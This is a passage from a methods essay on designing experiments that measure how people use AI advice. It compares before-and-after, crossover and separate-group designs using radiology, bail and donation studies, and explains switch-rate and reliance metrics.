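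*Balancing precision and retention in experimental design* points out that the promised gains assume that adding a first measurement doesn't shrink the sample. A longer questionnaire may drive some people away. List includes this among the assumptions of within-subject designs and calls it a "balanced panel", meaning that everyone has to stay for every round of measurement. Dropout is a small problem in a ten-minute online study, but a bigger one if the two answers are weeks apart or if people who disagree with the AI are more likely to give up.

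### Seeing how individuals differ

Paired answers also show how much the effect varies from person to person. List illustrates this with six dealers at a sports card market, each of whom quoted a man and a woman a price for the same item. The dealers didn't know the buyers were working for the researcher.

| Dealer | Price for the man | Price for the woman | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $105 | $125 | $20 |
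| 2 | $95 | $120 | $25 |
| 3 | $120 | $115 | −$5 |
| 4 | $100 | $100 | $0 |
| 5 | $110 | $130 | $20 |
| 6 | $130 | $130 | $0 |
| Average | $110 | $120 | $10 |

If each dealer had met only the first buyer to approach him, the researcher would have had three prices for women (dealers 1, 3 and 4) and three for men (dealers 2, 5 and 6). The difference between their averages is $1.67, far from the $10 in the full data. With all twelve prices, we can also see that no dealer's own difference was close to $10. Half of the dealers charged the woman at least $20 more, and the others charged her the same or slightly less.

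List also gives the general formula for the variance of individual effects, Var[Y(1)] + Var[Y(0)] − 2Cov[Y(1), Y(0)], where the covariance measures how much a person's outcomes with and without the treatment vary together. Researchers can estimate the two variances from separate groups but not the covariance, because nobody appears in both groups. For the same reason, separate groups gave only bounds on the number of errors corrected and introduced. In an advice study, knowing the covariance could show whether an average weight of advice of 0.5 comes from half the participants copying the AI and the other half ignoring it, or from everyone moving halfway, and a designer would respond quite differently to each.

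Participants' switch rates can also differ by chance. Suppose everybody has the same 40% chance of switching whenever they disagree with the AI, and each person has 20 disagreement cases. About one participant in ten will still switch at most 4 times or at least 12 times, and a researcher could easily mistake the low switchers for sceptics and the high switchers for followers. Chance alone gives these switch rates a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, so only variation beyond that suggests real differences in how people respond to advice. With a single case per person, the researcher can see who switched on that case but cannot tell whether they tend to switch.

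### What separate groups protect against

List describes an experiment by Uri Gneezy in which the choice of design changed people's judgments. Participants judged how unfair it was for a salesman to lie about a car's condition, leaving the buyer to pay for repairs costing either $250 or $1,000. Fifty people judged both versions and another fifty judged only one. Among those who saw only the $250 version, 36% called the lie very unfair. Among those who saw both, 18% said so about the $250 lie, presumably because it seemed mild next to the $1,000 one.

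In a before-and-after study, participants compare the AI's answer with one they have just given, so they will almost certainly notice if the two differ. Participants who see the AI's answer together with the case may never form their own opinion, and so may not notice that they would have disagreed. Using separate groups removes the initial question, which prompts this comparison and can reveal what the study is about.

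Greenwald (1976), in *Within-Subjects Designs*, accepted that earlier questions and treatments affect later answers, and sorted the effects into three kinds. People improve or tire (practice), they notice what the researcher is varying (sensitization), and one treatment may still be affecting them when the next begins (carry-over). But he objected to treating separate groups as the standard for judging other designs. He argued that seeing only one treatment is also a context, and may be an unusual one. For example, he thought a study of how much people trust different sources would be more realistic if each reader saw several, because newspaper readers see several on a page. He preferred separate groups for comparing phobia therapies, because patients don't normally go through several in a row.

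By the same reasoning, separate groups with concurrent advice suit a study of search engines that put an AI summary above the results, and the before-and-after design suits a study of lawyers who draft a clause and then ask a chatbot to check it. Greenwald also held that avoiding such context effects matters more than statistical efficiency when they would interfere with testing the hypothesis.

Charness, Gneezy and Kuhn (2012), in *Experimental methods*, likewise conclude that both designs have merits and that the choice depends on the question and on how researchers can carry out the study. List more specifically recommends testing the same people whenever they won't notice the comparison, as with the card dealers, which he calls a "stealth" design. He calls the design "overt" when participants know they are experiencing both conditions, and advises great care in using it. A before-and-after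 study of AI advice is nearly always overt, because the participant answers the same question again on the next screen. List would still allow it if the information is worth the risk, but not if researchers would gain statistical power by giving up a valid estimate.

Some questions can only be answered with separate groups. *An Experimental Study of AI Decision Support and Human Judgment* (Rønning, 2026) tested whether good advice makes people more willing to follow bad advice later. One group of managers got helpful AI advice on two business cases and the other got none. Both groups then gave an initial answer on a third case, saw misleading advice and could revise their answer. The same manager can't reach the third case both with and without having received the helpful advice, so the main comparison had to be between groups. The initial answers are still useful because they show which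 way each manager moved after seeing the misleading advice.

The study also shows how hard it can be to recruit enough people for such groups. Rønning planned for at least 200 people with leadership experience and extended the deadline because recruitment was slow, but recruited only 102, with 53 in one group and 49 in the other. If we treat the outcome as an ordinary average, groups of that size have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.55 standard deviations. The planned sample would have had the same chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4. Rønning warned in the registration that the study might be too small to detect modest effects. A null result would therefore count as insufficient evidence, not as proof that earlier advice makes no difference.

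### A donation decided twice, or only once

The £97 donation experiment in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* allows comparisons both within the same participants and between separate groups. Advised participants stated a preference before deciding, so that preference can be compared with their final decision. Their decisions can also be compared with those of the controls, who did not state a preference first. Of the 572 participants, 423 made the donation decision and the rest acted as human advisers.

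The average final donation was £25.80 in the group that talked to ChatGPT, £28.30 in the group that talked to a person and £30.40 in the group that got no advice. None of the differences was statistically significant. Based on the reported statistics, the £4.60 gap between the ChatGPT and no-advice groups has a standard error of about £2.90, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of roughly £10 to an increase of £1. The results are therefore consistent with no effect, but also with ChatGPT cutting donations by a third.

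The before-and-after comparison is much more precise. Initial preferences predicted final donations so well that the correlation must have been about 0.83. The correlation would be just as high if everyone had lowered their donation by £5, so it doesn't by itself show that the conversation had no effect. Assuming that initial and final donations varied about equally, the average change among the 144 people who talked to ChatGPT would have a standard error of around £1.20. This gave the researchers an 80% chance of detecting an average change of a little over £3, whereas the comparison with the control group would have needed a difference of about £8 for the same chance.

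The paired answers also show some large individual changes that the averages don't. Five of the 294 advised participants changed their donation by more than £50, and four of the five reduced it. Two of those four had planned to give almost everything but gave almost nothing. The adviser may have talked them out of it, or they may have reconsidered on their own or misread the first question. Nobody in the control group answered twice, so the experiment didn't measure how often people make such changes without advice.

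Asking the controls for an initial preference would also have made the group comparison more precise. If their answers had been equally consistent, the confidence interval for ChatGPT against no advice would have shrunk from about £11 wide to about £6. The researchers did gain this precision when comparing ChatGPT with human advisers, where adjusting for the initial preference reduces the standard error by a little over 40%, as much as roughly tripling the number of participants would. They still found no significant difference between the two.

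An initial answer can affect the advice as well as the person receiving it. When the researchers put the donation decision to the model directly, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. In the conversations, when it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, close to the £35.90 that human advisers suggested. The researchers think the model accommodated the user's perspective. A participant who has just settled on £20 can tell the chatbot so, and may then get advice based on that amount. A before-and-after study with a live chatbot may therefore partly measure the effect of advice that the study's first question has shaped. This cannot happen when the AI shows everyone the same prepared answer.

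### Whether a first answer would spoil the outcome

For some outcomes, an initial answer would interfere with what the researcher wants to measure. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied whether people still admit ignorance when an AI offers an answer. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and let people decline to answer. They chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong, and randomly assigned who could use the AI.

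In the first experiment, with 314 people, those without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, and those who could consult it declined 6% of the time. In a repetition with 310 people, the rates were 44% and 3%. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines, and the rates without payment for accuracy were 35% and 1%. Effects this large can be detected with small separate groups. The difference in the first experiment was about 0.9 standard deviations, so by the formula, around 20 people in each group should have been enough.

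If the researchers had used a before-and-after design instead, everyone would first have had to choose, without help, between guessing and saying "I don't know". Participants who had just admitted not knowing might have found it harder to present the AI's answer as their own, which would have made the AI's effect look smaller. Or they might have taken the second question as a prompt to give an answer, which would have made the effect look larger. Those who had already typed a guess would have had little reason to withdraw it. The compulsory first answer would also have made people consider whether they knew enough, when the researchers wanted to know whether people do this without being made to.

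How often participants decline to answer seems to be sensitive to small changes in procedure. In Marcoccia and colleagues' second study, participants also rated their confidence after every answer, and without AI or payment they declined to answer only 17% of the time. Marcoccia and colleagues suspected that the ratings encouraged guessing and dropped them from the next study, where the rate went back up to 32%. The two studies used different samples, so the ratings may not be the cause. But if they are, having participants give a complete extra answer before the advice would probably affect the rate too.

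Using separate groups limited what the researchers could learn about individuals. Without payment, people with access to the AI answered 9.2% of questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for those without it. The researchers conclude that some people must have given up answers that they knew or could have worked out. This follows from the totals alone, because at least 18 in every 100 answers must have gone from right to wrong to produce that difference. But the researchers can't tell which participants these were, or whether a person who would have said "I don't know" is more likely to adopt the AI's answer than one who would have guessed. An extra group that gave initial answers before getting access to the AI would have provided some evidence on both points without affecting the main comparison.

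### One decision per case

A court can't hold the same hearing twice, so Ben-Michael and colleagues compared different cases in the Dane County trial. The judge decided 943 cases without the tool's recommendation and 948 with it, so in one sense the trial tested the same participant in both conditions. Any tendency of the judge to be strict or lenient affects both sets of cases and cancels out, but differences between defendants don't, which is why the trial needed so many hearings. Even with that many, the estimated 5.6-point rise in agreement with the tool has a standard error of 2 points, so the true rise could be anywhere from about 2 to 10 points.

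The tool calculated a recommendation for every case, so researchers can separately analyze the cases where it recommended cash bail (the defendant must deposit money to be released) and those where it recommended release on a signature.

| Tool's recommendation | Judge set cash bail without seeing it | Judge set cash bail after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
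| Release on a signature | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| All cases | 238 of 943 (25%) | 243 of 948 (26%) |

Overall, the judge set cash bail about equally often with and without the tool. But the recommendations seem to have moved some decisions towards bail and others towards release, and these shifts nearly cancelled out. A researcher who looked only at the bottom row would conclude that the judge had ignored the tool. Splitting the cases by recommendation is legitimate because each recommendation was fixed before random assignment determined whether the judge would see it.

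The trial can also show whether the tool changed the number of wrong decisions, even though nobody knows how many there were. If the judge sets cash bail, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have behaved well after release on a signature. Ben-Michael and colleagues address this by relying on random assignment, which makes the two sets of cases alike on average. Suppose that out of every 100 defendants, the judge without the tool releases 60 who behave well and 15 who commit a new offence. With the tool, the judge releases 58 who behave well and 14 who offend. The number of defendants who would behave well if released is unknown, but it is the same in both sets on average, so if 2 fewer of them were released, 2 more must have faced unnecessary bail. The tool therefore prevented 1 wrong release and caused 2 wrong bail decisions, a net increase of 1 error per 100 cases. In the real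 data, the net change was close to zero.

The method assumes that the tool affects defendants only through the judge's decision. This assumption would fail if, for example, the judge told defendants their scores and this changed how they behaved. The method also classifies a decision as right or wrong based only on what the defendant would do if released on a signature. Determining whether cash bail would have prevented an offence requires stronger assumptions.

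The tool's performance without a judge is harder to measure. When the tool recommended release but the judge set bail, nobody could observe what would have happened after release, so the researchers could only calculate a range for the tool's error rate. The ranges were narrow enough to show that for missed court dates and new violent offences, the tool alone would have made more errors than the judge, mostly by recommending bail for people who didn't need it.

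To find out which individual decisions the tool changed, researchers could have asked the judge to write down a provisional decision before opening the score. This would have given a before-and-after record for each defendant, but writing down the first decision might have influenced the second (an elicitation effect). A judge who has written "release" may be more reluctant to impose bail.

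## Ordering and spacing the two answers

A researcher who wants people to answer both with and without AI must decide when to collect each answer. The advice can come seconds or several weeks after the initial answer, and the two answers can be about the same case or different ones. The table shows four arrangements for two participants, A and B, and four X-rays numbered 1 to 4.

| Arrangement | Participant A | Participant B |
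|---|---|---|
| Immediate revision | 1 alone, 1 with AI, 2 alone, 2 with AI, and so on | The same steps, with the X-rays in another order |
| Initial answers first | 1, 2, 3, 4 alone, then 1, 2, 3, 4 with AI | The same steps, with the X-rays in another order |
| Crossover with the same cases | 1, 2 alone and 3, 4 with AI; weeks later, 1, 2 with AI and 3, 4 alone | 1, 2 with AI and 3, 4 alone; weeks later, the reverse |
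| Crossover with different cases | 1, 2 alone, then 3, 4 with AI | 1, 2 with AI, then 3, 4 alone |

The top two are before-and-after designs. In the crossovers, chance decides which cases a participant judges with the AI and when.

### Immediate revision

With immediate revision, participants judge a case, see the AI's answer, and keep or change their own before moving to the next case. *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used this arrangement with eight practising radiologists who looked for prostate cancer on MRI scans. Each radiologist read 75 scans, 23 of them from men whose biopsies had shown clinically significant cancer. For each scan, the radiologists decided whether there was cancer, marked any suspicious area and rated their confidence. They then saw the AI's yes or no, with an outline around any suspected tumour, and gave a final diagnosis.

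On average, a radiologist disagreed with the AI on 22.6 scans and changed her diagnosis on 4.6 of them, or about 20%. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 66.2%, while the AI alone was right on 69.3% of scans. The 3-point gain equals 2.25 of the 75 scans. If it came entirely from the 4.6 changed diagnoses, about 3.4 of those changes corrected an error and 1.2 introduced one. The radiologists therefore seldom followed the AI when they disagreed with it, but chose fairly well when they did.

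Very little besides the advice can change between two answers given this close together. The median reading took 123 seconds without AI, and looking at the AI's output and revising added about 21 seconds, which is hardly enough time for readers to get tired or more skilled.

The short gap also makes the estimate more precise, as a later part of the same study shows. At least 30 days afterwards, the radiologists read 100 scans with the AI's verdict on the screen from the start, 50 of which they had read before. On those 50 scans, their accuracy had been 62.5% unaided and 65.7% after immediate revision, and it was 64.7% when they reread the scans with the AI. The two gains are similar, but the one-tailed p-value was 0.002 for immediate revision and 0.157 for the later reading. From these p-values, I estimate standard errors of about 1.1 and 2.2 percentage points respectively. A radiologist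 who rereads a difficult scan after a month will sometimes reach a different conclusion for no particular reason, which adds noise that immediate revision avoids.

(The later readings differed in other ways too. The radiologists had just seen statistics on their own accuracy and the AI's, and all of them did the two parts in the same order, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of showing the AI's verdict first.)

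The main weakness of immediate revision is that participants know help is coming. They may give a careless initial answer because they will get a second chance, or an unusually careful one because they want to outperform the AI. Suppose a radiologist working alone would be right 70% of the time, but takes less care when she expects help and gets only 67% of her initial answers right. If 72% of her final answers are right, the study will show a gain of 5 points, although having the AI raised her accuracy by only 2. Unusually careful initial answers would instead hide part of the benefit.

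Researchers can reduce this problem by basing payment on one answer drawn at random from the initial and final ones, so that a careless initial answer may cost the participant money. They can also withhold the advice on some randomly chosen cases without announcing which. Neither precaution stops advice on early cases from influencing initial answers on later ones. An elicitation effect is also a concern, because the participant has only just committed to her initial answer. In Chen and colleagues' interface, her initial diagnosis stayed on the screen while she looked at the AI's.

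### Different cases with and without advice

The other three arrangements appear in one experiment. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists judged chest X-rays of past patients. For each condition on a list, they used a slider to give the probability that the patient had it. The main analysis covers two of these conditions, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

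Radiologists worked in four information conditions: the X-ray alone, with the patient's clinical history, with the AI's probabilities, and with both. To score their answers, the researchers averaged the probabilities that five experienced chest radiologists gave for the same patients. They counted a medical condition as present if the average was above 50%. A radiologist's error is the absolute difference between her probability and this verdict (1 for present, 0 for absent), so if she says 30% and the verdict is "present", her error is 0.7.

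Radiologists differ greatly in skill and charge for every reading, so comparing separate groups would have been too expensive. In Design 1, each of 159 radiologists therefore worked in all four conditions, with 15 different patients per condition. The order of the conditions (24 were possible) and the choice of patients were both random.

Participants see each patient only once in this arrangement, so they have no earlier answer to remember. Each participant can finish in one session and gets concurrent advice. Her general tendency to overdiagnose largely cancels out in the comparison between her answers with and without advice.

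A radiologist's 15 patients with AI may happen to be easier than her 15 without, but these differences even out over many radiologists. In Design 1, for instance, the share of patients with cloudy lungs was between 15% and 17% in every condition. But nobody judged the same patient both with and without the AI, so the researcher can compare only averages, as with separate groups.

Carryover is harder to deal with because people may retain what they learn from the AI when they no longer have it. Suppose AI raises accuracy from 60% to 66%, and people who start with it learn enough to score 62% when they continue without it. Their two scores differ by 4 points, while those of people who start without AI differ by 6. The average is 5 points, 1 point below the true effect. Recruiting more people wouldn't correct this bias, and randomizing the order doesn't remove it because the carryover occurs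 in only one order.

One remedy is to teach people about the AI before the experiment, so they have less to learn during it. Agarwal and colleagues did this by showing every radiologist 50 example X-rays with the AI's predictions. Another is to analyse only each participant's first condition, before anything can carry over. When Agarwal and colleagues did this, the AI moved answers towards its prediction by 0.040 on the probability scale, the same as in the full data.

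The check is much weaker for accuracy. The estimated effect of AI on error was +0.011, with a standard error of 0.018, compared with 0.004 in the full data. The true effect could be anywhere from a reduction of about 0.02 to an increase of nearly 0.05, so the result is compatible with either no carryover or a good deal of it.

### The same cases after a washout

Agarwal and colleagues also wanted to know how an individual radiologist's view of a given patient changes when she sees the AI's prediction. They needed this to fit a model of how radiologists combine the prediction with what they already believe, and Design 1 couldn't provide it.

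In Design 2, 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients' cases in four sessions, at least two weeks apart. In each session they saw every patient once, with 15 patients in each of the four information conditions. The conditions rotated between sessions, so by the end every radiologist had judged every patient in all four conditions, a total of 240 readings per radiologist. The participants were staff radiologists at VinMec, a Vietnamese hospital group, because the design needed a partner who could guarantee that people would keep coming back for months.

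This arrangement removes differences in both skill and case difficulty. It also protects against drift, because every session contains readings with and without AI. Radiologists spent about 80 seconds less on an unaided reading in the fourth session than in the first, and their error was about 0.023 lower. The researchers conclude that order had no detectable effect on diagnostic quality, and the fall in error may well be chance, but it is several times larger than the AI's estimated effect on error. If all the unaided readings had come in the first session and all the readings with AI in the last, the estimate of the AI's effect would have included this fall.

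When people answer the same case twice, memory can make the AI's effect look smaller than it is. A radiologist who remembers the AI's prediction from an earlier reading no longer gives an unaided answer. If she reads the case without the AI first, she may remember her diagnosis and stick to it when she later sees the AI's prediction.

Agarwal and colleagues used data from the first two sessions to test whether radiologists remembered the AI's predictions. In session 1, radiologists had seen predictions for a randomly chosen set of patients. The researchers compared radiologists' session 2 answers for these patients with their answers for the others. If radiologists remembered the predictions, their answers for the first group should have been closer to the AI's. The researchers found no such shift, whether or not radiologists saw the prediction again in session 2. Showing the prediction in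 session 2 did clearly move answers towards it.

The test would catch strong memories but could miss weak ones. If each answer in session 2 were a blend of 90% fresh judgment and 10% remembered answer from session 1, the AI's full effect of about 0.040 would leave an effect of 0.004 in session 2. Estimates for single sessions of Design 2 have standard errors of around 0.007, so the test would probably miss a shift that small. This amount of memory would shrink the estimated effect in a two-session crossover by only a tenth.

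Researchers choose the length of a washout more by convention than by evidence. Agarwal and colleagues used at least two weeks and Chen and colleagues at least 30 days, and about four weeks is common in medical imaging. Nobody has established a minimum, and there probably isn't one that suits every kind of case. A transcript in which a man claims to have wrestled a bear is harder to forget than sixty similar chest X-rays, especially if the person reading the X-rays sees hundreds of others in between. A longer washout also gives participants more time to drop out or change in other ways. Researchers can reuse the test for remembered predictions at no extra cost, provided that they randomly assign which cases come with advice in the first session.

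Even with a perfect washout, a count of changed answers will include some that the AI did not cause. Suppose radiologists who read the same scans twice without AI would give a different yes-or-no answer on 12 scans in every 100. If they were given an AI that everybody ignored, the researcher would still find 12 changes in 100. These changes would tend to cancel out in the average, so the estimate of the AI's effect on accuracy would be sound, but a table of errors corrected and introduced would wrongly attribute them to the AI. With immediate revision, there are far fewer such changes.

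### All the initial answers first

Agarwal and colleagues added Design 3 in case some radiologists still remembered earlier predictions after two weeks. In this design, 35 radiologists read the cases of 50 patients without AI and then read the same cases again with it. Half of the cases included a clinical history in both rounds, so the AI provided the only new information in the second round.

No radiologist saw a prediction during the first round, so the AI's predictions cannot have influenced any initial answer, even indirectly through advice on other patients. When people revise each answer immediately, this indirect influence can affect their initial answers from the second case onwards. For example, they might learn from the AI that they have been overlooking enlarged hearts. In Design 3, only their final answers could reflect this learning, where it is arguably part of the benefit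 of having the AI.

The drawback is that everyone answers without AI first and with it second. The final answer differs from the initial one because of the AI, but also because the radiologist is looking at the patient a second time, has practised on 50 patients and may be tired. Roughly one round of work separates the two readings of a patient, which is a little over two hours at the average pace in Design 3. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that Design 3 alone can't distinguish the effect of a second reading from the effect of AI. They use the first two designs, in which the order varied, to argue that practice made no difference to accuracy.

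That argument doesn't work for reading time. Radiologists got faster with practice, and in Design 3 all the practice came before the AI, so someone using only that design might have concluded that AI sped them up. The researchers therefore left Design 3 out when they estimated how AI affects reading time. In the other two designs, AI made radiologists about 4% slower.

A study that uses only this arrangement needs a second-answer control group, which completes the second round without AI. The researcher also has to decide whether to show people their initial answers in the second round. If the answers are shown, people will be revising them, and the results will resemble those of immediate revision. If the answers are hidden, people who have forgotten them will judge the case from scratch, and some of their answers will change by chance.

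### Whether the arrangements agree

Agarwal and colleagues pooled all three designs and found that the AI's predictions influenced radiologists without making them more accurate on average. Without AI or clinical history, radiologists' probabilities differed from the AI's by 0.212 on average, and seeing the AI's prediction reduced this gap by 0.040. Their average error was 0.226, and it was 0.003 higher with the AI (standard error 0.004), so the 95% confidence interval excludes an improvement of more than about 2%. Clinical history reduced the error by 4%.

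The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but its predictions helped them when it was confident that a condition was absent and hurt them when it was uncertain, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The researchers could also group the readings by the radiologist's unaided answer, but only in Designs 2 and 3, which recorded that answer for the same patient. The AI helped radiologists who had been unsure and hurt those who had been confident that nothing was wrong.

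An appendix gives separate estimates for each design and session, adjusted for how far into the session each reading came. The table shows how far answers moved towards the AI's prediction and how much the error changed. A plus sign on the change in error means radiologists became less accurate.

| Design | Radiologists | Movement towards the AI | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: different patients | 159 | 0.040 | +0.002 |
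| 2: same patients, session 1 | 33 | 0.039 | +0.009 |
| 2: same patients, session 2 | 33 | 0.033 | −0.002 |
| 2: same patients, session 3 | 33 | 0.038 | +0.005 |
| 2: same patients, session 4 | 33 | 0.030 | +0.007 |
| 3: without AI, then with it | 35 | 0.046 | +0.002 |

The differences between the rows are no larger than chance would produce (p = 0.61 for movement and 0.92 for error). The three designs have different weaknesses, so their similar results are reassuring. If memory had badly distorted Design 2, or second readings had badly distorted Design 3, we would expect at least one of them to differ noticeably from Design 1.

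Still, these estimates don't establish that the designs agree closely. The difference in movement between Designs 3 and 1 has a standard error of 0.009, so the true movement in Design 3 could be anywhere from about 30% smaller to 60% larger than in Design 1. The researchers also didn't assign radiologists to the designs at random, so differences between the radiologists could hide a difference between the designs. The radiologists in Design 2 worked for one hospital group, while the others came through companies that read scans remotely. The AI was more accurate than 82% of the radiologists in Design 1 but only 67% of those in Design 2.

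None of the three designs used immediate revision. Medical imaging researchers call immediate revision "sequential" reading, and use "independent" reading to mean reading the images with and without the computer on separate occasions. *Effect of a Computer-Aided Diagnosis Scheme on Radiologists' Performance* (Kobayashi, 1996) tested both methods with 16 radiologists and 120 chest X-rays, half of which showed a lung nodule (a small round growth). It measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen image with a nodule as more suspicious than a randomly chosen one without. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

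| Method | Without the computer | With the computer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent reading | 0.894 | 0.940 | 0.046 |
| Sequential reading | 0.906 | 0.948 | 0.042 |

The gains are almost identical. Radiologists' unaided accuracy was slightly higher in sequential reading, when it should have been lower if knowing that help was coming had made them careless. They may have made a bit more effort, or the difference may be chance.

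I would be cautious about applying this result to modern AI. Kobayashi tested computer-aided detection from the 1990s, and a radiologist may find it easier to consider a suggestion from such a tool than to accept that an AI has contradicted the diagnosis she just gave. Two methods can also show the same gain in accuracy but differ in how often people change their minds.

### What the US regulator recommends

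The FDA still lists its September 2022 guidance on testing detection software as final. The recommendations are not binding. They cover software that directs a doctor's attention to suspicious parts of an image, but not software mainly intended to diagnose or to decide which patients a doctor should see first.

The FDA tells makers to consider when the software's marks appear during reading. It distinguishes concurrent use, in which the marks are visible from the start, from a "second read", in which the doctor looks at the image alone and then consults the marks. Makers do have a binding requirement to show that readers improve when they use the software according to its instructions, which in practice should largely settle the choice of arrangement. Immediate revision closely reproduces a second read. For software designed for concurrent use, immediate revision would test a way of working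 that the instructions don't describe, so a crossover is the more natural choice.

The FDA also accepts trials with real patients in ordinary clinical conditions, but says these may be impractical when a disease is rare. If 5 in every 1,000 people screened have cancer, a trial needs 20,000 people to include 100 cancers. Many studies therefore use archived images and include far more disease than a doctor would normally see. Half of Kobayashi's X-rays showed a nodule, and 31% of the scans in the main part of the prostate study showed significant cancer. Readers may become more suspicious when disease is this common, both with and without the AI, so their accuracy in such a study is a poor guide to their accuracy in practice. The FDA recommends that makers ask it to review their study plan before they begin, which seems wise because a wrong choice could waste several months of radiologists'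 time.

These rules may loosen. By early 2026 the FDA had invited comments on a petition on behalf of the company Harrison.ai. As Carey reports in *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, the petition would let companies with clearance for radiology AI add new capabilities without a new application, if they study the software's performance after release. According to the American College of Radiology (ACR), these companies would still have to meet the existing requirements but could choose more freely how to test. The FDA currently often recommends studies in which several readers each read many cases.

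### Choosing among the four

The choice between a before-and-after design and a crossover usually depends mainly on how people will use the AI outside the study. It also depends on whether the researcher needs to know what happened on individual cases or only the average effect.

- **Immediate revision** suits studies of switching, since it records what each person did on each case with the least noise. It is also the easiest to run online. It works best when participants have a reason to take the initial answer seriously, and when some of them, or some of the cases, get no advice.
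- **Initial answers first** is preferable when people could learn from the AI as they go and the researcher wants initial answers that are free of this learning. The whole study has to be short enough that people are not exhausted by the second round, and it needs a second-answer control group.
- **A crossover with different cases** is the simplest way to estimate the average effect of concurrent advice. It needs a large supply of cases, and chance should decide which of them come with advice for each participant. It's a poor choice if people are likely to learn a lot from the AI and apply it afterwards.
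- **A crossover with the same cases** gives the most information about concurrent advice, because each person judges each case both ways. It is worth the trouble when participants are scarce, cases are easy to forget and people will reliably come back.

The choice between the two designs may depend on how long each takes. Going by the median times in the prostate study, a radiologist needs about 3 hours to read 75 scans and revise each diagnosis immediately after seeing the AI's advice. Reading the scans once alone and once with AI on separate occasions would take about 5 hours. It would also require more radiologists, because the comparison is noisier.

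A researcher who can't decide between two arrangements, and has enough participants, can use both and check whether the results agree, as Agarwal and colleagues did. Randomly assigning participants to the arrangements is better than recruiting a different group for each. If immediate revision then shows a gain of 3 points and a crossover shows a gain of 6, the researcher will know that the gap isn't due to one group being more skilled or more trusting than the other.

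## Counting switches when answers are choices

When a study records an initial and a final choice for every case, almost all the common measures come from the same few counts. But they divide those counts by different totals, so the same data can suggest that people follow an AI too readily or that they hardly listen to it.

In an invented example, participants make 1,000 decisions between two options, such as whether a hotel review is genuine or fake. Their initial answers are right on 650, and the AI is right on 800.

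| Who was right at first | Cases | Switches to the AI's answer | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 540 | – | 540 |
| Only the AI | 260 | 130 | 130 |
| Only the participant | 110 | 33 | 77 |
| Neither | 90 | – | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 163 | 747 |

Participants disagree with the AI on 370 cases (the second and third rows combined). In this simplified example, nobody changes an answer that the AI agreed with. In real data a few people do, and a researcher should report how many.

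| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 747 / 1,000 | 74.7% |
| Switch rate | 163 / 370 | 44% |
| Switches as a share of all cases | 163 / 1,000 | 16% |
| Final agreement with the AI | (630 + 163) / 1,000 | 79% |
| Own errors corrected when the AI was right | 130 / 260 | 50% |
| Own correct answers kept when the AI was wrong | 77 / 110 | 70% |

### How each figure can mislead

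Final accuracy is almost 10 points higher than initial accuracy, but participants would have reached 80% by copying the AI every time.

The switch rate of 44% measures how often participants switched to the AI's answer, but not whether switching made them more accurate. If all 163 switches had been in cases where the AI was right, final accuracy would have been 81.3%. If participants had instead switched in all 110 cases where only they were right, and in 53 where the AI was right, it would have been 59.3%.

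Dividing by all cases makes the result depend on how often people initially disagree with the AI. If two groups both switch in 44% of disagreements but one disagrees half as often, its switch rate across all cases will be 8% instead of 16%. This denominator is still useful for some questions. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) defines reliance as the share of all tasks on which a worker changes her answer to the AI's, because it studies how workers behave when an evaluator can see that share. A researcher who wants to know how people respond to being contradicted should divide by disagreement cases.

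Final agreement is the easiest figure to misread. Participants' final answers matched the AI's on 79% of cases, but their initial answers, given before they saw the AI's, already matched on 63%. *From Text to Trust* (2025) accounts for this by measuring how often a group working without AI made decisions that matched its recommendations. An initial answer provides the same baseline for each participant.

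### Two ways to count overreliance

Researchers calculate overreliance (following wrong advice) and underreliance (rejecting right advice) differently. Some divide by all the cases where the AI was wrong, for overreliance, or right, for underreliance. Others count only those cases where the participant's initial answer differed from the AI's.

| | All cases | Disagreement cases only |
|---|---|---|
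| Overreliance | 123 / 200 = 62% | 33 / 110 = 30% |
| Underreliance | 130 / 800 = 16% | 130 / 260 = 50% |

The choice of denominator reverses the conclusion. A designer using the left-hand column would try to make people more sceptical of the AI, while one using the right-hand column would try to make them more willing to listen to it. The 123 cases of "overreliance" on the left include 90 in which the participant had made the same mistake unaided, so the AI did not cause those mistakes. It may have made people more confident in their wrong answers, but the answers alone cannot show this. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains, researchers cannot infer reliance from a case in which the person and the AI already agreed.

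In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments, of which ten used the first method and ten used the second. The other two used a third scheme, which classifies outcomes by whether the AI's influence was beneficial or harmful. The labels also differ, so the 130 good switches in the example would be "appropriate reliance", "correct AI reliance" and "beneficial over-reliance", respectively. Readers should therefore check the denominator of an overreliance rate before comparing it with another. Authors can help by publishing the four-row table of counts, from which anyone can calculate the rates.

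### Two ratios that belong together

The last two measures in the example come from *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023). Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of initial errors that people corrected when the AI was right, and relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of correct initial answers that they kept when the AI was wrong. Both ratios leave out cases where the person's initial answer matched the AI's.

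Either ratio is easy to raise at the expense of the other. Someone who always copies the AI scores 100% on RAIR and 0% on RSR, and someone who ignores it scores the reverse. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a milder trade-off. When the AI explained itself with examples, RAIR was between 0.3% and 32.9% higher than with explanations based on features of the case. Judged by RAIR alone, examples would look better, but RSR was between 0.8% and 19.8% lower than without examples.

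The two ratios also differ in how much they affect accuracy. In the invented data:

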